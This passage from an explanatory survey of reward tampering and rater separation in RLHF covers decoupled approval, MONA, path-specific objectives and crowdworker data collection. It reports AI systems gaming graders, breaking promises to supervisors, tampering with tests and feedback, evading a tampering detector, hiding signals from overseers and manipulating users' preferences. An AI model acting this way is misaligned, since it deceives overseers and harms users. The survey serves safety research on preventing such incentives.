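Separating raters from users does not solve this problem. A user who clicks thumbs-up right after the installation has seen the same log as an outside rater. Separation makes it worse in one respect, because a user who tries to run CUDA the next day will discover that it is missing, while the outside rater never will.

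### What raters believe about the model

The probability p in the installation example is a belief about the assistant. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether changing such beliefs changes people's ratings. One group of participants watched a simulated self-driving car drive well, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw neither video. Each group had 46 people after the researchers removed inattentive participants and made the groups equal in size. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each pair showing a faster drive and a more cautious one.

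The group that saw the crash favoured cautious driving more than the group that saw the good drive (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis also used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. The result suggests that a model's reputation can affect its ratings, though weakly.

Dandekar and colleagues suggest that developers regularly show raters how the current model behaves, to keep the raters' expectations accurate. The model's earlier behaviour would then affect its later ratings, much as a user comes to trust an assistant over a long chat, though the effect would be weaker.

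### When the grader becomes the target

In all these cases, a model can learn what scores well without any beliefs about a grader. It could also form beliefs about what its grader wants and act on them, which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Their experiments use an automated code grader, not a human rater.

Reward-seeking is hard to detect, because as long as the grader rewards what developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that cares about the developers' aims. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore gave models false beliefs that set the two apart. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers according to which the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred the opposite style. A second copy learned the reverse.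 For a style f, such as using double quotation marks instead of single ones, they measured

grader gap = (rate of f when the grader wants f and users don't) − (rate of f when users want f and the grader doesn't)

A positive gap means the model favors the grader over the users. The documents had to mention both the grader and the users, because if they described only the grader's taste, the model might treat it as the users' taste too and follow it for the users' sake.

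The team applied this method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The documents set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law against each other in pairs. Covering these pairs with three style choices took 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, which the team ran on 14 coding evaluations. On average, later checkpoints sided more strongly with the grader against each of the other three, while pairings without the grader changed much less. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

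A further test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to complete its task. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded completing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference (points) |
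|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model was under pressure to falsify reports. Some checkpoints also acted this way without any invented documents. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the work, gives an example. A user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

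Learning to cheat on tests made models more sensitive to the grader. On short Python tasks, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 points in a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that had learned to tamper with its tests. In a similar version of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run and mostly from short coding tasks, and involves no human raters. But the experiments show that a model can learn a grader's preferences from documents and act on them, and a chat model might do the same with published rating instructions. Rater separation also makes the grader and the user different parties, so a reward-seeking model that has to choose between them may favor the grader.

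### What a second reader can check

A misleading text has to fool a typical reader, and the developer can recheck it later by giving it to someone with more time or expertise or, if it is a program, by running a fuller set of tests. Wen and colleagues could count the wrong approvals because they had results from such checks. A rating that depends partly on a user's long history with a model is harder to check this way.

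The record must cover what the model did as well as what it showed the rater. In the CUDA example, the log looks clean, but the list of commands includes the instruction to discard errors. The second reader must also be harder to fool than the first. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few outputs may fall for the same arguments as the raters. Wen and colleagues also tested a detector based on a model's internal activity. A similar method had been almost perfect at catching a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but the detector did little better than guessing on the models from this experiment.

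Even a complete record of a model's actions may not show why it took them. The late o3 checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and a reviewer who saw only those actions would have had little reason to doubt its honesty.

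## Decoupled approval: learning only from ratings the action could not affect

Rater separation keeps the model from interacting with the people who rate it. That isn't always possible, since an assistant may have to learn from its own users. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) looked for a way to train an agent (a system that acts in some environment) even when it can influence every channel through which people give it feedback. They call such influence tampering. In their method, the agent takes one action and learns from the rating of a different action.

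### The algorithm

The method adapts policy gradients, the family of reinforcement learning algorithms that includes the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT. The policy π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and θ denotes the agent's weights. The feedback is approval, the rater's overall judgment of an action, including its likely consequences. Because the rater has already considered those consequences, the agent can aim for the best-rated action at each step without adding up future rewards.

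1. The agent observes the state s.
2. It draws an action a from its policy and carries it out, which leads to a new state s′.
3. It draws a second action k, the query, from the same policy and independently of the first. It does not carry out k.
4. The rater gives k an approval score, δ(s, k). If a tampered with the feedback, the agent receives a corrupted version of this score.
5. The algorithm multiplies the score it received by ∇ log π(k | s), the change in θ that makes k more probable, and moves the weights a small step by the result.
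6. The next round begins in s′.

Ordinary approval training samples only one action, so k and a are the same, and an action that corrupts the feedback also corrupts its own score.

Uesato and colleagues compare decoupled approval to having an agent describe each action to a person and wait for a score before acting. The score would always come before any tampering, but someone would have to be available at every step. With decoupling, the rater can answer later.

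### Why a shared offset cancels

No algorithm can learn from feedback that an agent corrupts in arbitrary ways. If tampering replaced every score with the same number, for example, the scores would contain no information. Uesato and colleagues therefore assume an additive offset c_s, a fixed number for each state s that shifts every rating received in that state equally, whichever action the rating is about. An agent that presses a button adding ten points to any score creates such an offset. The score arrives after the agent has acted, so the offset that matters is the one in the new state, and the agent receives δ(s, k) + c_s′. The average update is then

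E[(δ(s, k) + c_s′) ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c_s′] · E[∇ log π(k | s)]

The last term is a product of two separate averages because c_s′ depends on a, and the agent drew a and k independently. Its second factor, the expected score function, is zero:

E[∇ log π(k | s)] = Σ π(k | s) · ∇π(k | s) / π(k | s) = ∇ Σ π(k | s) = ∇ 1 = 0

The sums run over all possible queries k. The probabilities always add up to one, so no change to the weights can make every action more probable, and a bonus shared by all actions has no average effect. In ordinary approval training, the offset is large exactly when the rated action tampers, so the average can't be split this way.

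An example in the paper's appendix has two actions, working and tampering. Working has a true approval of 1 and doesn't change the score, while tampering has a true approval of 0 and adds 10 to the next score that arrives. If the agent is equally likely to choose either action and its only weight is the log-odds of working, ∇ log π is +0.5 for working and −0.5 for tampering.

| Action taken | Action rated | Score received | Push towards working |
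|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 + 0 = 1 | +0.5 |
| Work | Tamper | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Tamper | Work | 1 + 10 = 11 | +5.5 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 0 + 10 = 10 | −5 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the average push is +0.25, the same as if tampering had no effect on scores. Ordinary approval training produces only the cases in the first and last rows, which average −2.25, so the agent learns to tamper. The offset still makes decoupled training noisier, because single updates range from −5 to +5.5.

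Uesato and colleagues simulated this example 100 times with each method. The decoupled agent preferred working on more than 80% of steps in 95 runs, and the ordinary approval agent did so in none. They also generated 1,000 random tasks with ten states and four actions. The decoupled agent achieved at least 80% of its approver's true return in all of them, and the ordinary agent did so in 35%.

The proof covers a single update with a fixed policy. Over a whole training run, an agent that tampers often for a while also asks about tampering more often during that time, so queries about tampering tend to coincide with inflated scores. This was a problem for a version based on Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's score. The researchers corrected for it by giving more weight to updates about rarely queried actions. The agent reliably preferred working in 98% of runs with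 the correction and 15% without it.

### The Unlock Door experiment

The main experiment used REALab, DeepMind's simulated 3D world for studying tampering. In the Unlock Door task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 point each in a large room. Standing on a sensor opens a door to a large apple worth 10 points. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small apples first.

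The agent reads its feedback from the distance between two blocks in the room, and it can push, carry or throw both blocks. Moving one block corrupts only the next score, but moving the other corrupts all later scores. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the score the agent read ever differed from the true score by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
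|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Ordinary approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Untampered baseline | 6% | 14.8 |

The baseline agent received its rewards directly, not through the blocks. It gained nothing by moving them, so its 6% presumably reflects accidental knocks.

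Most of the improvement came from switching to approval and optimising one step at a time. An agent trained this way did not seek out blocks, but if it came across one while collecting apples, it threw the block to get a high score and then went back to the task. Decoupling removed this behaviour. Tampering rates for the approval agents varied by less than three points between training runs, so the drop from 18% to 6% is unlikely to be noise, but the difference in their returns is too small to mean much.

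The tampering detector was a neural network trained on labelled examples. It caught every episode of tampering by a standard agent that it had not been trained on. The researchers then penalised a new agent whenever the detector flagged possible tampering, and ended the episode if the estimated probability passed one half. The agent eventually learned to spin between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% of episodes it did so without triggering the cut-off.

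In these experiments, a network trained on uncorrupted rewards stood in for the human rater. It judged actions accurately but did not penalize tampering. On a second task, Seek-Avoid, the simulated rater did penalize it, and ordinary approval agents tampered in only 1% of episodes, which left almost no tampering for decoupling to prevent. The simulated rater also answered queries throughout runs of about 100 million steps, far more than people could rate. Uesato and colleagues add that people may find decoupled queries harder to judge because they have to imagine the results of an action that never happened.

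### Actions that raise only their own ratings

Uesato and colleagues think the assumption of an equal shift is too strong for many real settings. They name one exception, "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise ratings only for queries about themselves.

Suppose that tampering in the two-action example adds ten points only when the query is also about tampering. The score in the third row falls from 11 to 1 and its push from +5.5 to +0.5. The average push becomes −1, so the agent learns to tamper. If the agent tampers with probability t, the push towards working is proportional to 1 − 10t, so training discourages tampering when t is below 0.1. A rare action is seldom both taken and rated in the same round, which is why Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupling can work even where their assumption fails, provided self-aggrandizing actions are unlikely enough.

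Content-mediated influence is self-aggrandizing because invented evidence or a confident tone raises the score of the reply that contains it, but not the scores of the alternatives. It is also harder to deal with than the case above. In Unlock Door, a query about throwing a block doesn't move the block, but a rater has to read a persuasive reply to score it, and reading it is enough to be persuaded.

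Suppose the second action in the two-action example is a worthless but persuasive reply that gains ten points whenever a rater reads it. It now scores 10 in the second row as well as the fourth, and the average push is −2.25, the same as in ordinary approval training. Decoupling therefore has no effect here, even if the model rarely sends such replies.

### Decoupling and rater separation

A chat model trained with decoupled approval would sample two replies at each turn, send one to the user and learn from a rating of the other. Similarly, in InstructGPT's training, contractors scored replies that no user had received. In both cases, a reply cannot raise its own score through its effect on the user.

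An outside rater develops no fondness for the model, so the offset is zero. Decoupling allows the judge to be influenced but cancels the effect on average, so it could in principle work even if the user were the judge. In the earlier market stall example, each warm reply made the user add half a point to all later scores. If that bonus applied equally to every reply the model might have written, it would cancel out of the average update, as it would in a pairwise comparison.

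Real fondness probably doesn't affect all scores equally. A user who has grown attached to an assistant may raise their scores for affectionate replies and lower them for businesslike ones. Because this change depends on the reply, it does not cancel out, and the model can gain by first making the user attached and then being affectionate. An outside rater hasn't formed the attachment, so rater separation prevents this too.

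Decoupling would also be awkward to build into a consumer app. When a user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the action rated is the same as the action taken. To separate them, the app would have to show the user a second reply and ask them to rate only that one. The second reply might then influence the user too.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Decoupled approval builds on approval direction, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2014. Christiano's *Approval directed agents* describes an agent, Arthur, and an overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he thought about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur has no goal of its own that it might pursue in ways Hugh would dislike. The drawback is that Arthur acts only on ideas that look good to both of them, so a brilliant chess move that Hugh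 doesn't understand gets a poor rating.

In one version of Christiano's proposal, the agent, Arthur, learns from examples, and the human rater, Hugh, can rate any action at any time, including actions Arthur never took. Christiano claimed that Arthur "will make no effort to manipulate these judgments". But he noted that Arthur's predictions of Hugh's ratings depend on what Arthur expects to do, and he would not have used this version where the stakes were high. Uesato and colleagues specified that the rated action is drawn from the agent's own policy, which let them prove when the incentive to manipulate ratings disappears.

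Counterfactual oracles apply a similar separation to question answering. An oracle, in this literature, is an AI that can do nothing except answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, worried that it might manipulate its readers through the answers. In their design, a random "erasure" occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automated system waits to see what happens in the world and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If people do read the answer, the reward is zero. For a question about some future quantity F and an answer o, the reward could be

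R = −I · (F − o)²

where I is 1 if an erasure occurred and 0 otherwise. The best answer is the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads the prediction, and an answer that manipulates its readers earns nothing extra.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. Published predictions were partly self-fulfilling, because a company then earned 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the predicted figure. If a company would have earned 6 without a published prediction, publishing a prediction of 6 raised its profit to 7.8. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of published predictions would do best by predicting 10.5, because the company would then earn exactly that (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5). The counterfactual oracle learned to predict 6. Its error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones.

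This design also stops answers from influencing people through their content, since no human reads a rewarded answer. But it only works for questions that an automated system can later check. Asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. Most requests to a chat model, such as those for advice about a friendship, have no such check. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model the AI uses for planning.

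### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, adapted the approval approach to language models that work in several steps. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for an action includes the expected rewards of all later steps, so a model can learn to prepare a trick in one step and profit from it in another. MONA trains each action only on

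r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer recognises as useful. Unlike decoupled approval, MONA rates the action the model actually took.

The team at Google DeepMind compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks, using the same step-by-step rewards for both methods.

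- **Writing tests, then code.** Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. A grader checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, which its poor programs could pass. MONA scored lower on the measured reward but wrote programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests.
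- **Loan applications.** The model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model hid the nationality in the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably, and the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to the decisions.
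- **Camera Dropbox.** In a small grid world, an agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees this happen. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. With MONA, it pushed in one box, as intended.

In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on outcomes. A frozen copy of the model made the loan decision from each summary, and the quality of that decision set the summary's approval score. They describe this as conceptually related to decoupled approval, because the model in training can no longer coordinate with its future self. But the model learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy through the tone of the summary, and the cheating returned. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what happens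 when someone carries it out. Chat raters would create the same problem if they gave credit for a user's thanks.

A more capable predictor can cause this problem even if no one observes an outcome. If the overseer of the loan task consulted a prediction market, traders might spot the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing about the trick.

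MONA also depends on a good approver. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined the original team's released data for a neural network version of that task. Ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of cases, while MONA with an exact approver led to no cheating and to the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the exact approver with simple classifiers trained to recognise intended and cheating behaviour. The best run showed no cheating but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may not have learned enough to cheat.

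InstructGPT was trained on episodes of one reply, which already have MONA's short horizon, so MONA would matter more for chat models trained over whole conversations. MONA cannot prevent a single reply from winning approval improperly, and Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as an example. They also prove that the model still has an incentive to influence the approval score for its current action, for instance by making a rater believe the action will turn out well.

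Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because it may reduce performance and because developers could still detect and fix most cheating. Shah and Farquhar (2026) later presented it in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* as an alternative to their team's usual approach of helping overseers judge better.

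## Path-specific objectives: removing the reward for changing the judge

Decoupled approval stops an action from earning reward by corrupting its own rating. A more general approach lets the agent change its judge but leaves the effects of that change out of the reward. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) developed this approach in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* with recommender systems in mind. These systems can get more clicks by changing what their users like, and a chat model rated by its own users could raise its ratings in a similar way.

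### Tracing the path from reply to rating

The approach relies on causal influence diagrams, which Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, used to work out what a system has an incentive to do. A diagram has nodes for the agent's decision, its reward and other relevant facts about the world. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another. For a chat model whose user rates its replies, the arrows might be:

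reply → user's state of mind → rating

reply → rating

Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if a directed path, one that follows the arrows in a causal diagram, runs from its decision through that variable to its reward. The user's state of mind after reading the reply lies on such a path, because the reply affects it and it affects the rating. The user's mood before the chat also affects the rating, but it isn't on such a path because the reply can't change it.

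A path in the diagram makes an incentive possible but doesn't guarantee one, since a user's state of mind might not affect the score. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is. An incentive in this sense is a fact about the training setup. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes it from an intention, which concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its behaviour.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a recommender whose posts affect a user's opinions, where the posts and opinions both affect clicks. The recommender might get more clicks by showing posts that stir up strong emotions, because an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict. They suggest instead rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. That model must not learn from users whose opinions earlier posts have changed, so the developer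 could train it on posts offered one at a time.

### Delicate states

Farquhar and colleagues call part of the world "delicate" if it is both subtle, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for it, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate influence on it can easily cause harm. A user's fondness for an assistant is plausibly delicate, since nobody can say exactly how fond a user should be, and a model that tried to increase that fondness could do damage.

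A state can be subtle for several reasons. It may be wrong to rank its values, as with people's political views, or the designers may not trust themselves to describe the ranking correctly. The agent may be able to disable whatever would enforce the reward. The law may forbid trying to influence the state, as with a share price, or the designers may want to leave it to another system.

Farquhar and colleagues try to remove the agent's incentive to control a delicate state, so that designers don't have to specify what the state should be. This is safe only if the state is stable, meaning that actions aimed at something else are unlikely to harm it. They compare a manipulable but stable state to a puzzle box, which comes apart if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically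 while being pulled in many directions. One bad outcome is enough to show that a state is unstable, but they know of no general way to prove stability.

### Scoring a reply as if the user had not changed

Let U be the agent's total reward, a the action it is considering, and Z the delicate state. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores the action by

E[ U(a, Z_a) ]

where Z_a is how the delicate state develops after action a. The path-specific objective scores it by

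E[ U(a, Z_ā) ]

where Z_ā is how the delicate state would have developed after a default action ā. In words, the agent gets the reward that its action would have brought if the delicate state had developed as it would have under the default. Both formulas assume that the agent later acts as it currently expects to. The second one also blocks indirect routes, such as a reply that changes the topic, which in turn changes the user's mood.

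In the earlier market stall example, the user's fondness gave the warm replies a higher average score than the plain ones. If the default is a plain reply, the calculation holds that fondness at zero. The scores then match the outside reader's, so training favours the plain replies.

Developers usually can't measure this score by experiment, because they would need a user who had the conversation that the warm replies led to but felt as they would have felt after plain replies. In a simulation, a programmer can set the user's feelings to the required value. Elsewhere, the developer has to estimate them, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to do so.

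| Baseline | How it sets the delicate state | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Simulates what would have happened if a trusted policy had acted | A good simulation of the whole system |
| State | Applies a rule for how the state usually changes | Knowledge of how the state changes naturally |
| Fixed | Keeps the state at a recorded value, such as its starting value | A record of that value, and a state that changes little by itself |

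With any method, the estimate must not depend on the action being scored, or the incentive to change the judge returns. Farquhar and colleagues describe decoupled approval as a policy baseline in which the default is another sample from the agent's own policy. Rewarding a recommender for the original user's predicted clicks corresponds to the fixed baseline.

### Pushing someone into the river

A small example shows how the resulting agent behaves. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. Taking the long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the path, and the agent can get past only by barging them into the river. Barging itself earns no reward.

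An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short way, for a total of 10. If the designers instead treat the person's position as delicate and fix it at "on the path", the agent plans as though the short way is always blocked. Barging then gains nothing, so the agent takes the long way for a reward of 1. Under a reward that also subtracted 11 points for barging, the ordinary agent's choice would have been worth −1 and the path-specific agent's still 1. Penalising barging is easy here, but delicate states are meant to be those for which nobody can write the right penalty.

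Farquhar and colleagues also tested an agent with a 10% chance of acting at random at each step. It occasionally pushed the person into the river by accident and then took the short way, so its average reward rose to 1.43, or 0.9 with the penalty for barging included. They see this flexibility as an advantage, because the agent adapts to changes in the world without causing them on purpose.

The same flexibility could be a problem for a chat model. If a user is already attached to the assistant, a fixed baseline that starts from the present will treat the attachment as given, so the model can still gain from affectionate replies. The objective removes only the reward for creating an attachment, while an outside rater would also remove the reward for taking advantage of an existing one.

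### Recommendations that change readers' tastes

The second experiment used a simulation from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), with ten types of user and ten types of article. Clicking on an article makes users visit more often, and seeing a type of article makes them more interested in it. Twenty recommenders learn to predict clicks, and every ten steps the simulation replaces the worst of them with copies of the best.

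This copying is a form of selection. Each recommender learns only from immediate results, but one that has made its users more predictable scores better at the next comparison and so is more likely to be kept. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests as delicate but their loyalty as acceptable to influence, since good service should build it. They changed only the score used for selection, calculating it as if users' interests had developed under one of the three baselines. The policy baseline, for example, assumed random recommendations.

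All three versions slowed the drift in users' interests, with similar accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. The policy baseline did slightly better than the others. Users' loyalty changed about as fast as before, as intended. But their interests were still not stable, and even completely random recommendations caused some drift. In this simulation, people come to like whatever they see, so an accurate recommender that keeps showing them the same topics changes their tastes even without an incentive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues couldn't say how much drift would have been acceptable, because they didn't know what should happen to users' preferences.

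### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues had proposed a different remedy for the incentive that selection creates. In one of their tests, an agent repeatedly plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by one point. An agent trained only on its immediate reward should never cooperate, and with ordinary training, agents learned not to. When the researchers added an outer loop that copied the most successful agents, large populations often learned to cooperate.

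Cooperation is harmless in this game, but it has the same structure as a warm remark that makes one reply slightly worse and later ratings higher. A company that trains on one reply at a time but chooses between model versions by their users' long-run ratings might therefore still end up with a model that builds relationships.

Context swapping trains several agents in parallel copies of the environment and moves each agent to a different copy after every step. An agent that sacrifices reward now leaves the benefit to whichever agent arrives next, so it gains no advantage when the outer loop compares the agents. In chat, the equivalent would be having a different version of the model answer each message. Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, although some small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

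Swapping agents between environments did not work well in the recommendation simulation. Farquhar and colleagues note that the agents eventually return to environments they have already influenced, which weakens the incentive without removing it, and that the copies diverge over time. In their own runs, swapping slowed drift at first because it slowed learning. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, which led to more drift.

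### What an outside rater removes

Rater separation removes the causal arrow from the user's state of mind to the rating. The reply still affects the user, but that effect no longer changes the rating. The developer doesn't need a causal model, a way to measure fondness or a decision about which of the user's feelings are delicate. Separation also covers kinds of influence that nobody thought to include in a diagram.

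The graphical test can also show where separation is incomplete. If the rater reads the user's thanks, a new path runs from the reply through the user's state of mind and next message to the rating. A weaker path can form between rounds of training, because users who enjoy a warm assistant may stay longer and write more of the prompts that raters see in the next round. The path from the reply through the rater's own impression to the rating always remains.

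Even when every path through the user is removed, a model may change its users as a side effect. Armstrong and Gorman (2021) raised this problem for the recommender diagram in *Counterfactual control incentives*. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate it with a user who would be radicalised by the articles they find most interesting. A recommender optimised only for interest would radicalise this user as reliably as one optimised to radicalise them. Similarly, if outside raters prefer patient and sympathetic replies, and such replies make lonely users attached, training will increase attachment even though attachment doesn't affect the reward.

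A model may also have motives that did not come from the reward. In their later work on MONA, Farquhar and colleagues warn that if developers give a model a "character", it may pursue schemes that its reinforcement learning doesn't encourage.

Rewarding a model for leaving users unchanged would also create problems. Krueger and colleagues distinguish giving a model no incentive to change people's preferences from giving it an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer giving it no incentive, because people should be free to change their minds when they hear a good argument.

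### When people's preferences change

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) question whether any rule of this kind is enough. In their model, an AI system's actions can change a person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. A person may judge the same action differently in different states, so a designer has to choose which state's judgement counts.

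In one example, Bob gives 10 points for each step at which the system leaves him alone. The first time it shows him conspiracy theories, he gives −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then gives 100 each time he sees more. Over three steps, converting Bob earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 points, while leaving him alone earns 30. A system that maximises Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him.

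Carroll and colleagues class path-specific objectives among methods that judge actions by the preferences the person would have had without the AI. Such a method leaves Bob alone, but it fails in two of their other examples:

- **Clickbait.** Clickbait pleases a trusting reader at first, but then makes the reader disillusioned and harder to please. A method that keeps judging by the trusting reader's preferences never registers this cost, so it keeps recommending clickbait. A system that looked far enough ahead at the reader's real reactions would stop.
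- **The reluctant poet.** Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. If an assistant motivates him to become one, he will dislike the life. His original preferences still favour it, so the method pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

The clickbait example also shows a drawback of separating raters from users. The separation removes the penalty for harmful influence as well as the reward for influence that raises ratings. A user who has stopped trusting an assistant may rate its later replies lower, but an outside rater might never learn that the user has lost trust.

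Carroll and colleagues give another example with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. She doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but after exercising she is glad of the nudges. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but might want it to nudge Diana. No formula that uses only the ratings can do both, because the two cases are mathematically identical.

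Each of the eight objectives compared either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. The most careful one lets a system act only in ways that every version of the person would consider at least as good as doing nothing, so for both Bob and Diana the system does nothing. The examples are tiny and invented, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would fail with real users.

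Choosing the default is also difficult. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist, he would keep getting conspiracy theories under a fixed baseline. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that anchoring people to their current values may prevent the experiences through which values often change. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that people form preferences through interaction, and that even asking about a preference can alter it. If so, it may be unclear what a user's preferences would have been without the assistant.

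Kanwal and Tran propose governing how AI systems influence people, so that preferences develop without manipulation and in ways people endorse on reflection. But someone would have to decide which changes in a user are good. Farquhar and colleagues designed path-specific objectives to avoid that decision.

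## Crowdworkers who both chatted with the model and rated it

A developer who uses raters who aren't the model's users doesn't have to decide which changes in a user are good. OpenAI used such raters for InstructGPT, but at Anthropic in the same year, the workers who chatted with the model also rated its replies.

### How Anthropic collected its data

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), a crowdworker typed a message into a chat window and got two replies. The worker picked one and continued the conversation from it. A conversation typically contained about four of these choices.

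For the helpfulness data, workers asked for any help a text-based assistant could give and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. Training then favoured the other one. The team collected the data in three batches as the model improved.

| Batch | What the workers talked to | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
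|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A language model trained to act as if it had just read examples of good dialogue | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The same model, showing only replies that a reward model had picked, usually from 16 candidates | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | Models trained with reinforcement learning, refreshed about once a week for five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

When the team reviewed its workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, it found that roughly 20 of them had produced about 80% of the data. If that share held for the helpfulness comparisons in the base batch, each of the 20 made on average about 1,760 choices in 440 conversations. The team kept the workers whose conversations were the most sophisticated and varied, hired others through Upwork, and talked to the whole group daily on Slack.

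During the online phase, workers from this group chatted with models that had learned from the group's earlier choices. If they preferred sympathetic replies, the model they chatted with about a week later would be more sympathetic. Williams and colleagues consider this closer to training on user feedback than to ordinary annotation. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes John Schulman as saying that having the same person chat and rate probably leads to sycophancy, especially when that person is a user.

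### Did chatting change the ratings?

Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time, on a sample of about 320 comparisons. InstructGPT's outside contractors had agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Too much else differed between the two projects to attribute the gap to what people learn or feel while chatting. Anthropic had not selected its workers for agreement, and the team suspected the sample was unrepresentative because the reward model also did worse on the sample than on the full test set.

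The largest reward model matched the researchers' judgments slightly more often than the workers did, although it was trained on the workers' choices. Training on many people's choices may have averaged out some individual quirks, including any fondness for the chat model that only a few workers felt.

Bai and colleagues also had workers review each other's conversations, which came close to testing the effect of separating raters from users. The reviewers rated each choice between replies, as well as the conversation as a whole. Their agreement with the original worker was a poor guide to the quality of a conversation. Workers who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, since better conversations made the choice between replies harder. The reviews were done for quality control, so they don't show how a model trained on the reviewers' choices would have differed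 from one trained on the original workers'.

If goodwill built up over a chat and distorted workers' choices unpredictably, the reward model should have predicted later choices less accurately. It was somewhat more accurate on the first turn, but its accuracy hardly changed after that. This is weak evidence against a distortion, because the reward model's input included the earlier turns, so it could have learned any bias that most workers shared.

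### Who judged at other companies

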